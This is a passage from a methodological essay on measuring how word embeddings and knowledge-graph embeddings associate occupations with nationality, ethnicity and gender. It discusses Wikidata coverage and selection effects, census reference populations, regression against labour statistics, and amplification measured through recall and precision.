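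Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, changed the frequency of one word in the original text. When they removed most sentences containing "he", GloVe vectors ranked "war" and "battle" as more female than "hostess". The same pattern appeared when they compared "african" with "european" and changed only the frequency of "european". Using distances instead of cosines did not remove the link between frequency and similarity. They suggest comparing groups whose words are about equally frequent, or duplicating texts until they are.

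A bias measure that mostly reflects word frequency can still correlate with independent data, as van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues found in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022). In tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, they measured how strongly Black names were associated with unpleasant words. This correlated at 0.23 with residents' average scores on a test of implicit racial bias. Controls for poverty, education, population and region left the coefficient at 0.22, but controlling for how often Black names appeared reduced it to 0.06. The vectors placed rare words near unpleasant ones, so the measure mostly identified places where few Black people lived. They report that name frequency explained all five outcomes they studied, but the evidence is weaker for residential segregation, where the coefficient was −0.12 with either set of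 controls and only its statistical significance changed.

None of these experiments used a knowledge graph, but entity vectors could have the same problem. A word vector's length tends to vary with the word's frequency, and a dot product grows with length. If "actor" and "restaurateur" pointed in the same direction but the vector for "actor" were twice as long, its nudge score would be twice as large. Using TransE, Bourli found that popularity correlated positively with her projection scores for occupations leaning Catholic (0.58) and negatively for those leaning towards the United Kingdom (−0.32). She counts sensitivity to popularity as a strength of her measure, but it makes the scores harder to interpret, because a high score could mean a strong link or just a common job.

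### How close to zero is neutral?

A count threshold sets how much data an occupation needs, while a neutral band sets how small a difference must be for researchers to ignore it. They are easy to confuse because a band can also act as a crude minimum count.

With Bourli's one-point band for ethnicity, two German holders and no African American ones are enough to label a job German, because her sample has so few German people. Labeling a job African American takes seven African American holders. Her band for religion is 0.1 points, and a single Jewish or Catholic holder is enough to exceed it.

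*Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* also uses a neutral band of one percentage point, but applies it to the classifier's success and false-alarm rates for men and women. If an occupation has 100 men and 100 women, about ten of each are held out for testing. With ten of each, their success rates can differ only in steps of ten points, so only an exact tie counts as neutral.

Combining a band with an interval avoids this problem. Suppose researchers decide in advance to ignore rate ratios between 0.75 and 1.33. If the whole interval lies inside the band, the occupation is neutral. If the whole interval lies outside, the occupation leans towards one group. If the interval crosses an edge of the band, there is too little data to decide. Publisher, with an interval of 4.7 to 18, leans Jewish, while restaurateur, with an interval of 0.07 to 3.6, is undecided.

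Keidar and colleagues suggest using a significance test to label relations as biased or unbiased. In a large graph, such a test would flag even very small differences. Guitarists are 1.21 times as common among British people in Wikidata as among Americans, with an interval from 1.14 to 1.28. The difference is statistically clear, but guitarist would fall within this neutral band.

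## Why people in a knowledge graph are not a country's workforce

Most people in Wikidata are notable in some way, and some jobs make people notable far more often than others. *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* (Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) sorts 2.29 million people with Wikipedia biographies by field. Culture accounts for 30.6%, sport and games for 27.7%, leadership (half of it politics) for 27.0%, and science and exploration for 11.9%. Farmers, librarians and printers fall into a leftover category of 2.1%, along with criminals and the relatives of famous people.

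Who appears in a knowledge graph depends on ease of data entry as well as fame. Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, counted 9,028,271 people in Wikidata. They attribute the large share of researchers, 20%, to "availability bias", because programs can import journal authors in bulk. They also describe "interest bias", in which the topics that volunteers care about dominate the data. For example, the second most common place of death was a concentration camp.

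Kraft and Usbeck instead attribute the excess of researchers to people's tendency to write about unusual things. Bulk imports explain the excess better, since many other jobs are just as unusual. Kraft and Usbeck also give 2% as the share of researchers in the United States, but in Radstok and colleagues' paper that figure is the share of people with a PhD.

### How selection changes a rate ratio

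Let coverage be the probability that the graph includes a worker, along with their group and occupation. For group A and an occupation o, Bayes' rule gives

A's rate in the graph = A's rate in the workforce × (coverage of A's workers in o ÷ coverage of all A's workers)

Dividing this by the same equation for group B gives

rate ratio in the graph = rate ratio in the workforce × (A's coverage within o ÷ B's coverage within o) × (B's overall coverage ÷ A's overall coverage)

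In the invented example below, countries A and B each have 100 million workers, and engineers are twice as common in A. The graph includes the same share of engineers in both countries, but the share of all workers it includes is four times as high in A as in B.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in the workforce | 2,000,000 (2%) | 1,000,000 (1%) |
| Coverage of engineers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
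| Engineers in the graph | 200 | 100 |
| Coverage of all workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| All workers in the graph | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Engineers as a share of workers in the graph | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The rate ratio in the graph is 2 × 1 × ¼ = 0.5, so engineering looks like an occupation of country B. The graph contains twice as many engineers from A as from B, but they make up a smaller share of the people from A because A's total is much larger.

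The distortion comes from the graph over-representing some occupations more strongly in one country than in the other. Covering one country better overall does not distort the ratio by itself. If the graph covered A's engineers four times as well as B's, the same factor as for workers overall, the two factors would cancel and the ratio would be 2 again.

Comparing engineers with another occupation cancels out the effect of overall coverage. Suppose lawyers are 1% of workers in both countries, and the graph covers 1 in 5,000 of them. The graph then has 200 lawyers from each country, so it has one engineer per lawyer in A and half an engineer per lawyer in B, which gives the correct ratio of 2. This works only because the graph covers lawyers equally well in both countries, which researchers would also need evidence for.

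The equation also gives the amount of selection needed to explain a result. In Fisher and colleagues' copy of Wikidata, economists are 18 times as common among people labelled Jewish as among people labelled African American. If the real rates were equal, editors' preference for economists over other people would have to be 18 times as strong for Jewish people as for African Americans. Wikidata's many athletes explain little of this ratio. American football and baseball players make up about 16% of the African Americans in the data, and leaving them out would lower the ratio to about 15.

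### What coverage studies have found

Most coverage studies compare a country's share of the people in Wikidata with its share of the world's population. Kronk's figures, from August 2026, are the newest. Western Europe and North America have about 53% of the citizenship statements and 14% of the world's population, so they are overrepresented by a factor of 3.8, although Kronk gives 5.50. Norway, with fewer than six million people, has 3.39% of the statements, nearly as many as Indonesia (4.07%), which has about 280 million people. These percentages may change because Kronk's download was probably incomplete. It contained 6.5 million people, while Radstok and colleagues had counted 9.0 million five years earlier.

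Differences between individual countries can be much larger. Das and colleagues found 259,067 people, living or dead, with French citizenship in Wikidata and 55,083 with Indian citizenship, although India has about twenty times as many inhabitants. Relative to population, Wikidata therefore has roughly 100 times as many French people as Indian people.

Poor coverage can make a bias measure look more robust than it is. For each country or region, Das and colleagues compared the 80 occupations that TransE ranked as most male with the 80 that ComplEx ranked as most male. They measured overlap as the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.70 for Kenya and 0.01 for the United States, and they named Kenya among the places where the two models agreed relatively well. But there were only 100 Kenyan occupations to rank, so two lists of 80 drawn at random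 would overlap by about 0.67. With the 1,886 American occupations, random lists would overlap by about 0.02. In both countries, the models agreed about as much as random lists would. This test covered only gender, but rankings by nationality would have the same problem.

Shaik and colleagues found that Europeans made up 57.10% of the people with a recorded citizenship and 66.82% of the engineers. They compared both figures with Europe's share of the world's population, 8.80%. For engineers, Europe's share of the world's engineers would be a better comparison, but the researchers did not have that figure.

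Their figures still allow a comparison within Wikidata. Dividing a region's share of engineers by its share of all people gives 1.17 for Europe, 1.45 for South America and 0.30 for Asia. Engineers are about four times as common among the Europeans in Wikidata as among the Asians, and slightly more common still among the South Americans. The figures for Africa are unusable because they are all 0.00, even though Das and colleagues found 14,535 South Africans. The zeros are probably there because the study counted only the 50 most frequent countries.

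The results for race are harder to interpret. White people made up 37.63% of those with a recorded ethnic group, compared with 17.80% of the world's population. Shaik and colleagues conclude that Wikidata underrepresents every other race, but their table also shows higher shares in Wikidata than in the world for Black people (18.60% against 14.83%) and Asian people (39.35% against 31.14%). The world figures are also doubtful, because 24.57% of people are classified as Middle Eastern by race, while only 5.55% live in Middle Eastern countries.

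### Missing labels are a form of selection

A person without a recorded nationality or ethnic group drops out of any comparison between groups. This may have a large effect on Shaik and colleagues' figures for scientists in Wikidata. Scientists are about three times as common among Europeans as among Asians when people are grouped by citizenship, but about 80 times as common among white people as among Asian people when they are grouped by race. The categories differ, since many Asian people are citizens of Western countries, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more plausible explanation is that editors rarely state an ethnic group for Asian scientists.

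Kronk tested whether such gaps follow a pattern. For citizenship, birthplace and occupation, other recorded facts, such as a person's gender or period of birth, seemed to explain which values were missing. Researchers could then correct for the gaps by giving more weight to people from groups whose values are often missing. For ethnicity, whether a value was missing seemed to depend on the ethnicity itself, which weighting cannot correct for. Kronk points out that nobody can prove this without seeing the missing values.

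Missing citizenship labels also affect occupations differently. Saletti, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *DIVINWD*, studied 766,572 authors of scientific articles in Wikidata. Among those with a known country, 88% had no citizenship in Wikidata, so the researchers used software to guess it from their names. A comparison based on Wikidata's citizenship statements would therefore leave out most of these authors. Guessing from names does not solve the problem, because it would build an association between names and nations into a study of how nations are associated with occupations.

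Records of politicians are much more complete. According to *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026), Wikidata has an occupation, a party and other basic facts for about 98% to 100% of 4,325 parliamentary speakers, though it records a place of study for only 24%.

Coverage of an occupation can also depend on the language of the source. About 80% of the French politicians in Laouenan and colleagues' database have no biography in English. A graph built only from English Wikipedia would leave them out and make politics look more British and American than it is.

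The graph also records more about some people than others. Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025), in *Filling in the Blanks?*, cite a study in which Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western ones. They distinguish gaps that Wikidata's editors create from gaps that come from society or from the editors' sources. Editors can fix only the gaps they create, but both kinds change the rate ratio in the same way.

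### Choosing a reference population

*Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* describes the gender and age imbalances in its data as sampling bias that "mimics the inequalities found in the actual world". The same may not be true of occupations, because selection into the graph can reverse a real difference, as in the engineering example. Checking this requires a reference population, and the right population depends on the question.

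| Reference population | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | Does the association match who does the job? | A mismatch could come from selection or from training |
| Everyone on a professional register | Does the graph cover one group's professionals better than another's? | It doesn't show how common the profession is in each group |
| Notable people in an independent source | Does the graph match another selection of prominent people? | Both sources may favour the same people |

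Claims about a nation's workers need the first of these. Researchers can measure coverage within an occupation directly from a professional register, as a study of gender among American biologists shows. According to WIAReport's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026) and ThePrint, David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar listed all 5,825 tenured and tenure-track biology professors at 146 leading research universities and found that 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had a Wikipedia biography.

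The coverage ratio is therefore 1.25, with a 95% interval of about 1.05 to 1.49. Women made up 36% of the professors but 41% of those with biographies. The gap may be larger between men and women of the same rank, because women held only 30% of the full professorships, and senior professors are probably more likely to have a biography. The same method would work for nationality or ethnicity if the register recorded them.

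Because a coverage gap might reflect differences in achievement, a study reviewed by The Signpost (2019) compared scholars in one profession using measures such as citation counts. It still found persistent inequities in who had a Wikipedia biography. Factors other than achievement also affect coverage. In a study of German professors described by The Signpost (2026), networking raised the odds of having a biography by a factor of 1.43, and social media activity raised them by a factor of 1.25.

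The third option suits a narrower question, such as whether a model treats prominent people from two countries alike. National biographical dictionaries are one possible source, but it can be hard to find one that is independent of Wikidata. *Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques* (Martel and Villeneuve, 2026) compares the gender gap in about 100 biographical resources, including Britannica and the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*. The editors of those resources chose the people, but the data used to compare them come from Wikidata. Laouenan and colleagues built their database from Wikipedia and Wikidata, so it is not independent at all.

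### Why nationality and ethnicity are harder than gender

Nearly every census records sex, usually in the same two categories, but there is no such common standard for nationality or ethnicity. Grouping people by citizenship, birthplace, ancestry or self-chosen ethnic group produces a different set of people each time. A researcher who compares people listed by citizenship in Wikidata with people listed by birthplace in a census is comparing different groups, even if both sources use the label "Lebanese".

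Migration makes the difference larger. Suppose that 5% of country A's citizens live abroad, and that 10% of these emigrants are engineers, compared with 2% of citizens at home. If emigrants are also five times as likely to appear in the graph, engineers will make up 3.7% of A's citizens in the graph, nearly twice their share in a census of country A. Scientists may well be overrepresented in this way, since Saletti and colleagues found that institutions in Europe and North America attract researchers from every region.

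Some countries do not collect figures on occupation by ethnic group. France's census, for example, records nationality and birthplace but not race or ethnicity.

Wikidata's occupations also don't match those in official statistics exactly. Wikidata can list several occupations for one person, while a census usually records only the main job. Wikidata's categories can also be much narrower. American statistics count guitarists with other musicians and singers, and rabbis with other clergy. Official categories differ between countries too. The United States has a separate code for economists, whereas Britain groups them with actuaries and statisticians. Before comparing two countries, researchers have to merge occupations until the categories cover the same jobs in both, and the merged category can hide the difference they wanted to study.

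A graph also mixes people from different centuries, while a census describes one moment. At least 51% of the German parliamentary speakers were dead. Radstok and colleagues found that the most common ethnic group in Wikidata was Greek among people born in the eighteenth century (over 400 people) and African American among those born in the twenty-first (just over 100). Shaik and colleagues suggest leaving out everyone with a recorded date of death. This would help, but the remaining people would still include many who are retired.

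Countries also change over time. Someone born in Lviv in 1910 could have lived under Austria-Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union without moving, and the city is now in Ukraine. Laouenan and colleagues used a rule to decide which states to combine. For example, they counted the successive French republics as France but kept the Soviet Union separate. A different rule would assign some people to another nationality and change the rates for both countries.

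### What official sources record

The American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million addresses a year, records people's detailed occupation, race, Hispanic origin, ancestry and country of birth. It also records whether they are US citizens, but not which other citizenships they hold. It is therefore a good source for comparing the occupations of African Americans and other Americans, or of people born in Britain and people born in India. But it covers only people living in the United States, so it cannot show what most British or Indian workers do.

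Researchers also cannot use the survey to check the link between "economist" and Jewish people, because the Census Bureau does not collect data on religion and does not report "Jewish" as an ancestry even when people write it in. They could use the survey for the African American side of the comparison, but would need another source, such as a private survey, for the Jewish side.

The 2021 census of England and Wales measured ethnicity and religion more directly than citizenship. It asked people to choose from 19 ethnic categories and included a voluntary question on religion, so it can show how many Jewish people work in a given occupation. It also recorded country of birth and passports held. Passports are a close proxy for citizenship, but they miss citizens who don't have one. Scotland and Northern Ireland run their own censuses.

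The International Labour Organization publishes figures from national labour surveys for comparing countries. Many of its tables use only ten broad occupational groups, one of which, "professionals", includes engineers, doctors, lawyers, economists and writers. These tables could show whether professionals are more common in one country than in another, but not whether economists are. Some separate migrants from other workers, but they have no common set of ethnic categories.

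The OECD's database on immigrants in its member countries combines census and survey data by country of birth, education and occupation. Researchers can use it to see what work people from a given country do after they move to an OECD country. Together with figures from the country of origin, it could help them estimate how much emigrants contribute to the occupations the graph records for a nationality.

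## Comparing association scores with census figures

When official figures cover the groups and occupations being studied, researchers can test how closely association scores follow the real workforce. They plot one point per occupation, with the real difference between two groups on one axis and the score on the other, and fit a straight line through the points. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) uses this method, called linear regression, to compare word vectors with US census data.

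### From job titles to residuals

The procedure has five steps:

1. Match each occupation to official job codes. The match is rarely exact. Garg and colleagues merged chemical and electrical engineers into "engineer", and counted chemists under both "chemist" and "scientist".
2. For each occupation, find group A's share of the workers who belong to either group.
3. Convert the share to log-odds, the logarithm of share ÷ (1 − share). This scale treats a rise from 1% to 2% as much larger than a rise from 50% to 51%. Then subtract the log-odds of A's share of all workers, which leaves the log rate ratio.
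4. Fit the line: score = intercept + slope × log rate ratio + residual.
5. Inspect the residuals, the gaps between the actual scores and the line.

In the invented example below, group A has 100,000 workers and group B has 400,000.

| Occupation | Workers in A, B | Log-odds of A's share | Log rate ratio | Score | Score on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 100, 100 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 0.10 | 0.144 | −0.044 |
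| Economist | 200, 400 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.092 | 0.078 |
| Nurse | 2,000, 8,000 | −1.39 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.040 | −0.020 |
| Driver | 1,500, 12,000 | −2.08 | −0.69 | −0.03 | −0.012 | −0.018 |
| Farmer | 250, 4,000 | −2.77 | −1.39 | −0.06 | −0.064 | 0.004 |

The correlation is 0.87, so the points lie fairly close to the line. But the score for economist is almost twice what the line predicts, so a high correlation does not rule out a stereotype about a particular job. It also does not show that the scores are accurate, because the correlation would be the same if every score were doubled.

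The intercept, 0.04, is the predicted score for an occupation that is equally common in both groups. Without the subtraction in step 3, the intercept would be 0.144, the predicted score for an occupation with equal numbers of people from each group. Neither figure proves an overall lean towards group A unless zero is a neutral score, and for nudge scores it often isn't.

The slope, 0.075, is how much the score rises when the log rate ratio rises by 1. With nudge scores, doubling the step length would double the slope, so its size doesn't show whether the model exaggerates real differences. To measure exaggeration, researchers need the association scores and the census figures on the same scale. They could convert the model's predictions into a predicted rate for each group and take the log of the ratio of those rates. A slope of 1 would then mean that the model reproduced real differences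 on average, and a slope above 1 would mean that it exaggerated them.

Even then, random error in the census variable flattens the line:

measured slope = true slope × reliability

Reliability is the fraction of the census variable's variance that comes from real differences rather than error. If the true slope is 1.25 and the reliability is 0.7, the measured slope is 0.875, so a model that exaggerates the real differences would seem to understate them.

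A residual contains everything the line leaves out, including stereotypes, uneven coverage, mismatched job codes and chance. Some distortions also don't show up in the residuals. If a model doubled every real difference, the line would be steeper but the residuals would all be zero.

### Surnames and the US census

Garg and colleagues used surnames to represent ethnic groups in word vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. They chose 20 surnames each for Hispanic, Asian and White Americans, such as Garcia, Chen and Anderson, and averaged each group's surname vectors. They scored each occupation by how much closer its word's vector was to one average than to another. They left out Black Americans because their method of choosing surnames produced almost the same list for Black Americans as for White Americans.

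The scores predicted each group's share of an occupation in the 2010 census, relative to White workers. For Hispanics, the p-value was below 0.00001 and r², the fraction of the variation explained by a fitted line, was 0.279. For Asians, the p-value was 0.041 and r² was only 0.065. For women, with 2015 figures, r² was 0.499.

The table lists the ten occupations most closely associated with each group of surnames.

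| Surnames | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | Housekeeper, mason, artist, janitor, dancer, mechanic, photographer, baker, cashier, driver |
| Asian | Professor, official, secretary, conductor, physicist, scientist, chemist, tailor, accountant, engineer |
| White | Smith, blacksmith, surveyor, sheriff, weaver, administrator, mason, statistician, clergy, photographer |

"Smith" is first on the White list because it is a common surname as well as a trade. Garg and colleagues excluded it from the regressions, along with words such as "conductor" that name more than one job. Weaver, Mason and Baker are also surnames, and in each case the surname and the trade share a single lower-case vector. This overlap does not explain every result, since "baker" is on the Hispanic list.

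The surnames also cover more people than the census, which counts only workers in the United States. For example, news stories about governments in Asia may have helped put "official" and "secretary" on the Asian list. The 20 Asian surnames are mostly Chinese, so the result may not apply to other Asian groups.

Garg and colleagues used separate vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on books and other historical texts. The average Asian score across occupations rose along with the share of Asian workers in those occupations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated. An average over all occupations also cannot show whether the scores followed changes in particular jobs.

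Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) studied race and gender together in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*. They sorted 143 occupations into four categories, such as White men and Black women, first using word vectors and then using 2022 US labour statistics. The category for White men contained 59% of occupations when they used the vectors and 48% when they used the statistics. The two classifications agreed on only 57% of individual occupations, so similar totals don't show that the same jobs are in each category.

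Charlesworth and colleagues found the 57% agreement no better than chance, but they appear to have used 50% as the chance level. With four categories of these sizes, two unrelated classifications would agree on about 37% of occupations, so 57% is well above chance. Agreement rose to 69% when they kept only occupations with a clear majority in the real figures. Some of this agreement may come from gender rather than race, since an occupation had to match on both.

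### How much the set-up matters

In the 2017 preprint of *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison for women with other vectors. The r² was 0.462 with the Google News vectors, 0.127 with vectors from a large web crawl, and 0.085 with vectors from Wikipedia and newswire text.

*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) used vectors from the same combination of Wikipedia and newswire text to compare the gender associations of 62 occupations with British employment statistics. The correlation was 0.57, whereas the r² of 0.085 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.29. The choice of occupations, gender words and country can therefore matter as much as the vectors.

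The direction of the regression matters too. In the preprint, Garg and colleagues predicted women's share of each occupation from its score, pooling all the decades. The line passed close to zero, which suggested that occupations with equal numbers of men and women had neutral scores. But in the 2018 version, they report that the scores of such occupations leaned male in every decade.

The preprint's coefficients can produce both results. They imply an average log-odds of about −1.73 for women's share and an average score of about −0.05, with an r² of 0.235. Predicting the share from the score gives an intercept of 0.06, which is close to zero. Predicting the score from the share, as the 2018 version seems to do, gives −0.038, a clear male lean. When the data are noisy, a regression pulls its predictions towards the average of the variable being predicted, and the average score leaned male,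 so an intercept from such data is poor evidence of an overall bias.

Garg and colleagues also argue that a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade, but the preprint's slopes are less consistent than that. If the lines pass through zero, a score of −0.05 corresponds to 9% women in 1910 and 25% in 1990, although the difference between the two slopes is only about twice its standard error.

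### Adding stereotypes as a second predictor

A sharper test asks whether scores follow the workforce or people's stereotypes about it. Garg and colleagues ran it in the preprint, for gender only. They had ratings of how stereotypically male or female people considered 44 occupations, collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They put both predictors into one regression:

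score = intercept + b₁ × census log-odds + b₂ × stereotype rating + residual

Used alone, the ratings had an r² of 0.66 and the census figures had an r² of 0.41. When both were included, the ratings remained significant (p below 0.00001) but the census figures did not (p above 0.2).

Garg and colleagues then predicted both the scores and the ratings from the census figures, and found a correlation of 0.65 between the two sets of residuals. Jobs with more female scores than the census figures predicted also tended to have more female ratings than predicted. They concluded that the vectors matched human stereotypes more closely than they matched actual employment.

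These results also show how closely the two predictors overlap. The correlation between the residuals is

(r(score, rating) − r(score, census) × r(rating, census)) ÷ √((1 − r(score, census)²) × (1 − r(rating, census)²))

The first two correlations are 0.81 and 0.64, the square roots of 0.66 and 0.41. The result is 0.65 only if the correlation between ratings and census figures is roughly 0.79. At that value, b₁ is almost zero, which fits the joint regression.

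The 2018 version omits the joint regression from its main text and gives 0.811 for the residuals. This value is hard to reconcile with the version's other results, because it would require ratings and census figures to correlate at either 0.38 or 0.96, and in both cases the census figures would have stayed significant in a joint regression. It is also nearly the same as the plain correlation between scores and ratings, 0.809, so the earlier value of 0.65 is easier to trust.

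### Why the stereotype may win too easily

The stereotype and census predictors have a correlation of 0.79 across the 44 occupations, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. The 95% interval for the census effect extends about 0.3 on either side of zero, compared with a stereotype effect of about 0.8 on the same scale. The makeup of the workforce could therefore have a moderate effect of its own that the test did not detect.

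Error in the census variable is a more serious problem. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrate it in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, using simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation over 120 days was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. But controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat instead left a correlation of 0.33, so ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths. This false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

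More data makes the problem worse because the leftover correlation becomes easier to detect. Perrett and Kanopka (2026) write in *Measurement Induced Confounding* that researchers still often overlook this.

The census figures in the gender test resemble the heat ratings. They describe American workers in one year, but the news articles cover a longer period and probably other countries. The researchers also matched job codes to single words by hand. The stereotype ratings might have done better partly because they captured the mix of men and women in the news more accurately. If the ratings measured that mix perfectly and the census variable had a reliability of 0.62, the three correlations would be the same. Perfect ratings are implausible, but part of the apparent stereotype effect could arise this way.

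Words with two meanings are another source of error. "Secretary" is first on the preprint's list of occupations that leaned more male than the workforce figures predicted. Most office secretaries are women, but the word also appears in news articles about secretaries of state and defence. Sutton and colleagues likewise found "secretary" among the most male occupations in their vectors. Researchers should therefore check a word's meanings before calling a large residual a stereotype. An ethnic version of the test would have a similar problem with surnames such as Mason and Baker, which are also occupations.

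The Mechanical Turk workers who gave the ratings may not represent Americans in general, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. Raters may also have learned their stereotypes from the same kind of news used to train the vectors, or based their answers on who they thought did the job. The test can show that scores and stereotypes agree, but not which came first.

### Freebase vectors and American workers

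Du and colleagues compared their Freebase vectors with American figures for 2018, again only for gender. Because the two sources classify occupations differently, they matched them many-to-many, so one Freebase occupation could correspond to several census categories, and one census category to several Freebase occupations. They kept occupations with at least 400 recorded people and at least one person of each sex.

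The table gives the correlation between the log-odds of men's share and each measure. The second column averages men and women separately before combining the two averages. The error gap already does this, so it has only one value.

| Measure | Average over everyone | Men and women averaged separately |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge score | 0.470 | 0.590 |
| Flip effect | 0.480 | 0.610 |
| Error gap | – | 0.668 |

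The reported p-values imply that the comparison used about 38 occupations. With so few, the 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.69 for the lowest correlation and from 0.44 to 0.81 for the highest. The ranking of the measures could easily change with a different set of occupations.

### Does agreement with the census validate a bias measure?

Du and colleagues treat these correlations as evidence that their measures are valid. Agreement with the census shows that a measure responds to gender. But a measure that agreed perfectly would estimate who does each job, and could not reveal a stereotype that differs from reality.

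The error gap may have the highest correlation because it depends partly on the proportions of men and women among an occupation's recorded holders. A count of the men and women Freebase lists in each occupation might match the census even better. Du and colleagues do not report that comparison, so their results do not show that the vectors add information beyond the counts.

The error gap for animators leans female, although most animators in Freebase are men. If most real animators are also men, this result lowers the correlation with the census and counts against the measure. But someone looking for associations that the facts do not explain would want a measure to find such cases.

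Sutton and colleagues met the same conflict when they tried to eliminate gender bias by removing the direction between "himself" and "herself" from every word vector. The correlation between the occupations' gender scores and British employment fell from 0.57 to 0.18 and was no longer significant. The procedure worked as intended, but it made the vectors worse by the standard of census agreement.

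A bias measure needs a test that can separate bias from real occupational proportions. The two-predictor regression is meant to do this. Another option is to build an artificial graph in which two groups do the same jobs at the same rates, add a known skew to a few occupations, and check whether the measure identifies all of those occupations and no others.

### Running the test for nationality

A nationality test needs stereotype ratings and census figures for the same attributes, but Garg and colleagues had only one or the other. For traits such as "industrious", they had surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Princeton students reported which traits they associated with Chinese people. The answers predicted how strongly the traits were associated with Chinese surnames in vectors from the same decades (r² = 0.146), and changes in the answers between 1933 and 1969 predicted changes in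 the vectors (r² = 0.472). But censuses don't record such traits. For occupations, Garg and colleagues had census shares by ethnicity but no ratings of ethnic stereotypes. Charlesworth and colleagues had no separate ratings either.

A test for British and American people in a knowledge graph could work as follows:

1. Merge occupations until British and American official codes cover the same jobs. Leave out jobs such as life peer, which citizenship rules largely reserve for one group.
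2. Calculate each job's log rate ratio from official figures for the period in which the recorded people worked. Calculate its standard error as well, so that the analysis can allow for error.
3. Ask people in several countries how strongly they associate each job with being British or American. Ask a separate group to estimate the percentage of each nationality that does the job, because a generic belief can differ from a statistical one.
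4. Train the vectors with several random seeds and average each job's association score.
5. Predict the scores from the log rate ratio and the stereotype rating together. Include the job's frequency in the graph, since some measures give common jobs higher scores.
6. Repeat the analysis with a model that allows for measurement error, over a range of plausible reliabilities. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models for this purpose.

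If the stereotype rating still predicted the scores at every plausible reliability, that would be good evidence that the vectors contain information beyond real occupational differences. This extra information might still come from the choice of people in the graph. Editors who associate comedy with Britain, for example, might record more British comedians.

The test would also need far more occupations than the earlier studies used. Researchers would need about 260 to have an 80% chance of detecting a stereotype effect of 0.2, a quarter of the effect found for gender. This estimate assumes that the ratings and the official figures overlap as much as they did for gender, and that the regression explains half the variation in the scores. International tables with ten broad occupational groups could not support such a test, and even detailed national codes might not leave 260 jobs after merging.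 Similar jobs, such as singer and songwriter, would also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated jobs.

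## Separating skew in the data from what training adds

A census can show whether a model's associations match the real workforce, but many groups have no suitable census. A narrower question needs only the graph and the model: is a group difference larger in the model's predictions than in the facts it trained on? If so, the model has amplified it. On a logarithmic scale,

amplification = log rate ratio in the predictions − log rate ratio in the training data

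In the first invented example, economists were 3 times as common in group A as in group B in the graph, and 3.6 times as common in the predictions. The amplification is 0.18, which corresponds to a factor of 1.2. A value of zero means the model reproduced the graph's proportions, including any distortion introduced by editors' selection.

Researchers often use "amplify" more loosely. In *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs*, Chuang, Lai and colleagues (2022) write that graph neural networks, which build each entity's vector partly from its neighbours' vectors, amplify bias in the data. In their illustration, "engineer" has a probability of 0.625 for men and 0.375 for women because the graph has more male engineers. But if 62.5% of the recorded engineers are men, these probabilities match the data and the model hasn't amplified the bias. They also studied nationality, but in relation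 to salary rather than occupation.

### Predicted jobs and recognised workers

Keidar and colleagues used their profession classifier for two tests. The first, which produced the citizenship and birthplace figures given earlier, compares how often the classifier predicts a profession for each group:

predicted-rate gap = |share of A predicted to hold the job − share of B predicted to hold the job|

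A gap of zero is called demographic parity. The other test conditions on the true occupation. It considers only people whom the graph records as holding the job, and compares how many of them the classifier recognises:

recall gap = |share of A's true holders recognised − share of B's true holders recognised|

Keidar and colleagues call this "predictive parity" and describe it as a test of precision, the share of people predicted to hold a job who do hold it, but their formula measures recall. Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, distinguish precision from recall.

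The table shows two invented models. Each group has 1,000 people, and neither model wrongly predicts that anyone is an economist.

| | Economists in A | Economists in B | Rate gap | Rate ratio | Recall in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the graph | 30 | 10 | 2.0 points | 3.0 | – |
| Predicted by the even model | 24 | 8 | 1.6 points | 3.0 | 80%, 80% |
| Predicted by the uneven model | 27 | 5 | 2.2 points | 5.4 | 90%, 50% |

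Both models fail demographic parity, but even a perfect model would fail it, with a gap of 2 points, because the graph itself contains a difference. Only the uneven model has a recall gap, and only it amplifies the difference.

Recall and amplification are linked because a group's predicted rate equals its recorded rate times recall divided by precision. Dividing this equation for group A by the same one for group B gives

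predicted rate ratio = recorded rate ratio × (A's recall ÷ B's recall) × (B's precision ÷ A's precision)

For the uneven model, this is 3 × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) × 1 = 5.4. Unequal recall therefore amplifies or shrinks a difference unless unequal precision cancels it out, so a study of amplification needs both figures. A model can have 80% precision and 80% recall in both groups, which would leave the rate ratio unchanged. Schwertmann and colleagues cite a theorem as proof that precision and recall cannot both be equal across groups in realistic cases, but the theorem only rules out cases where false-alarm rates are equal too.

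### A recall gap without a faulty model

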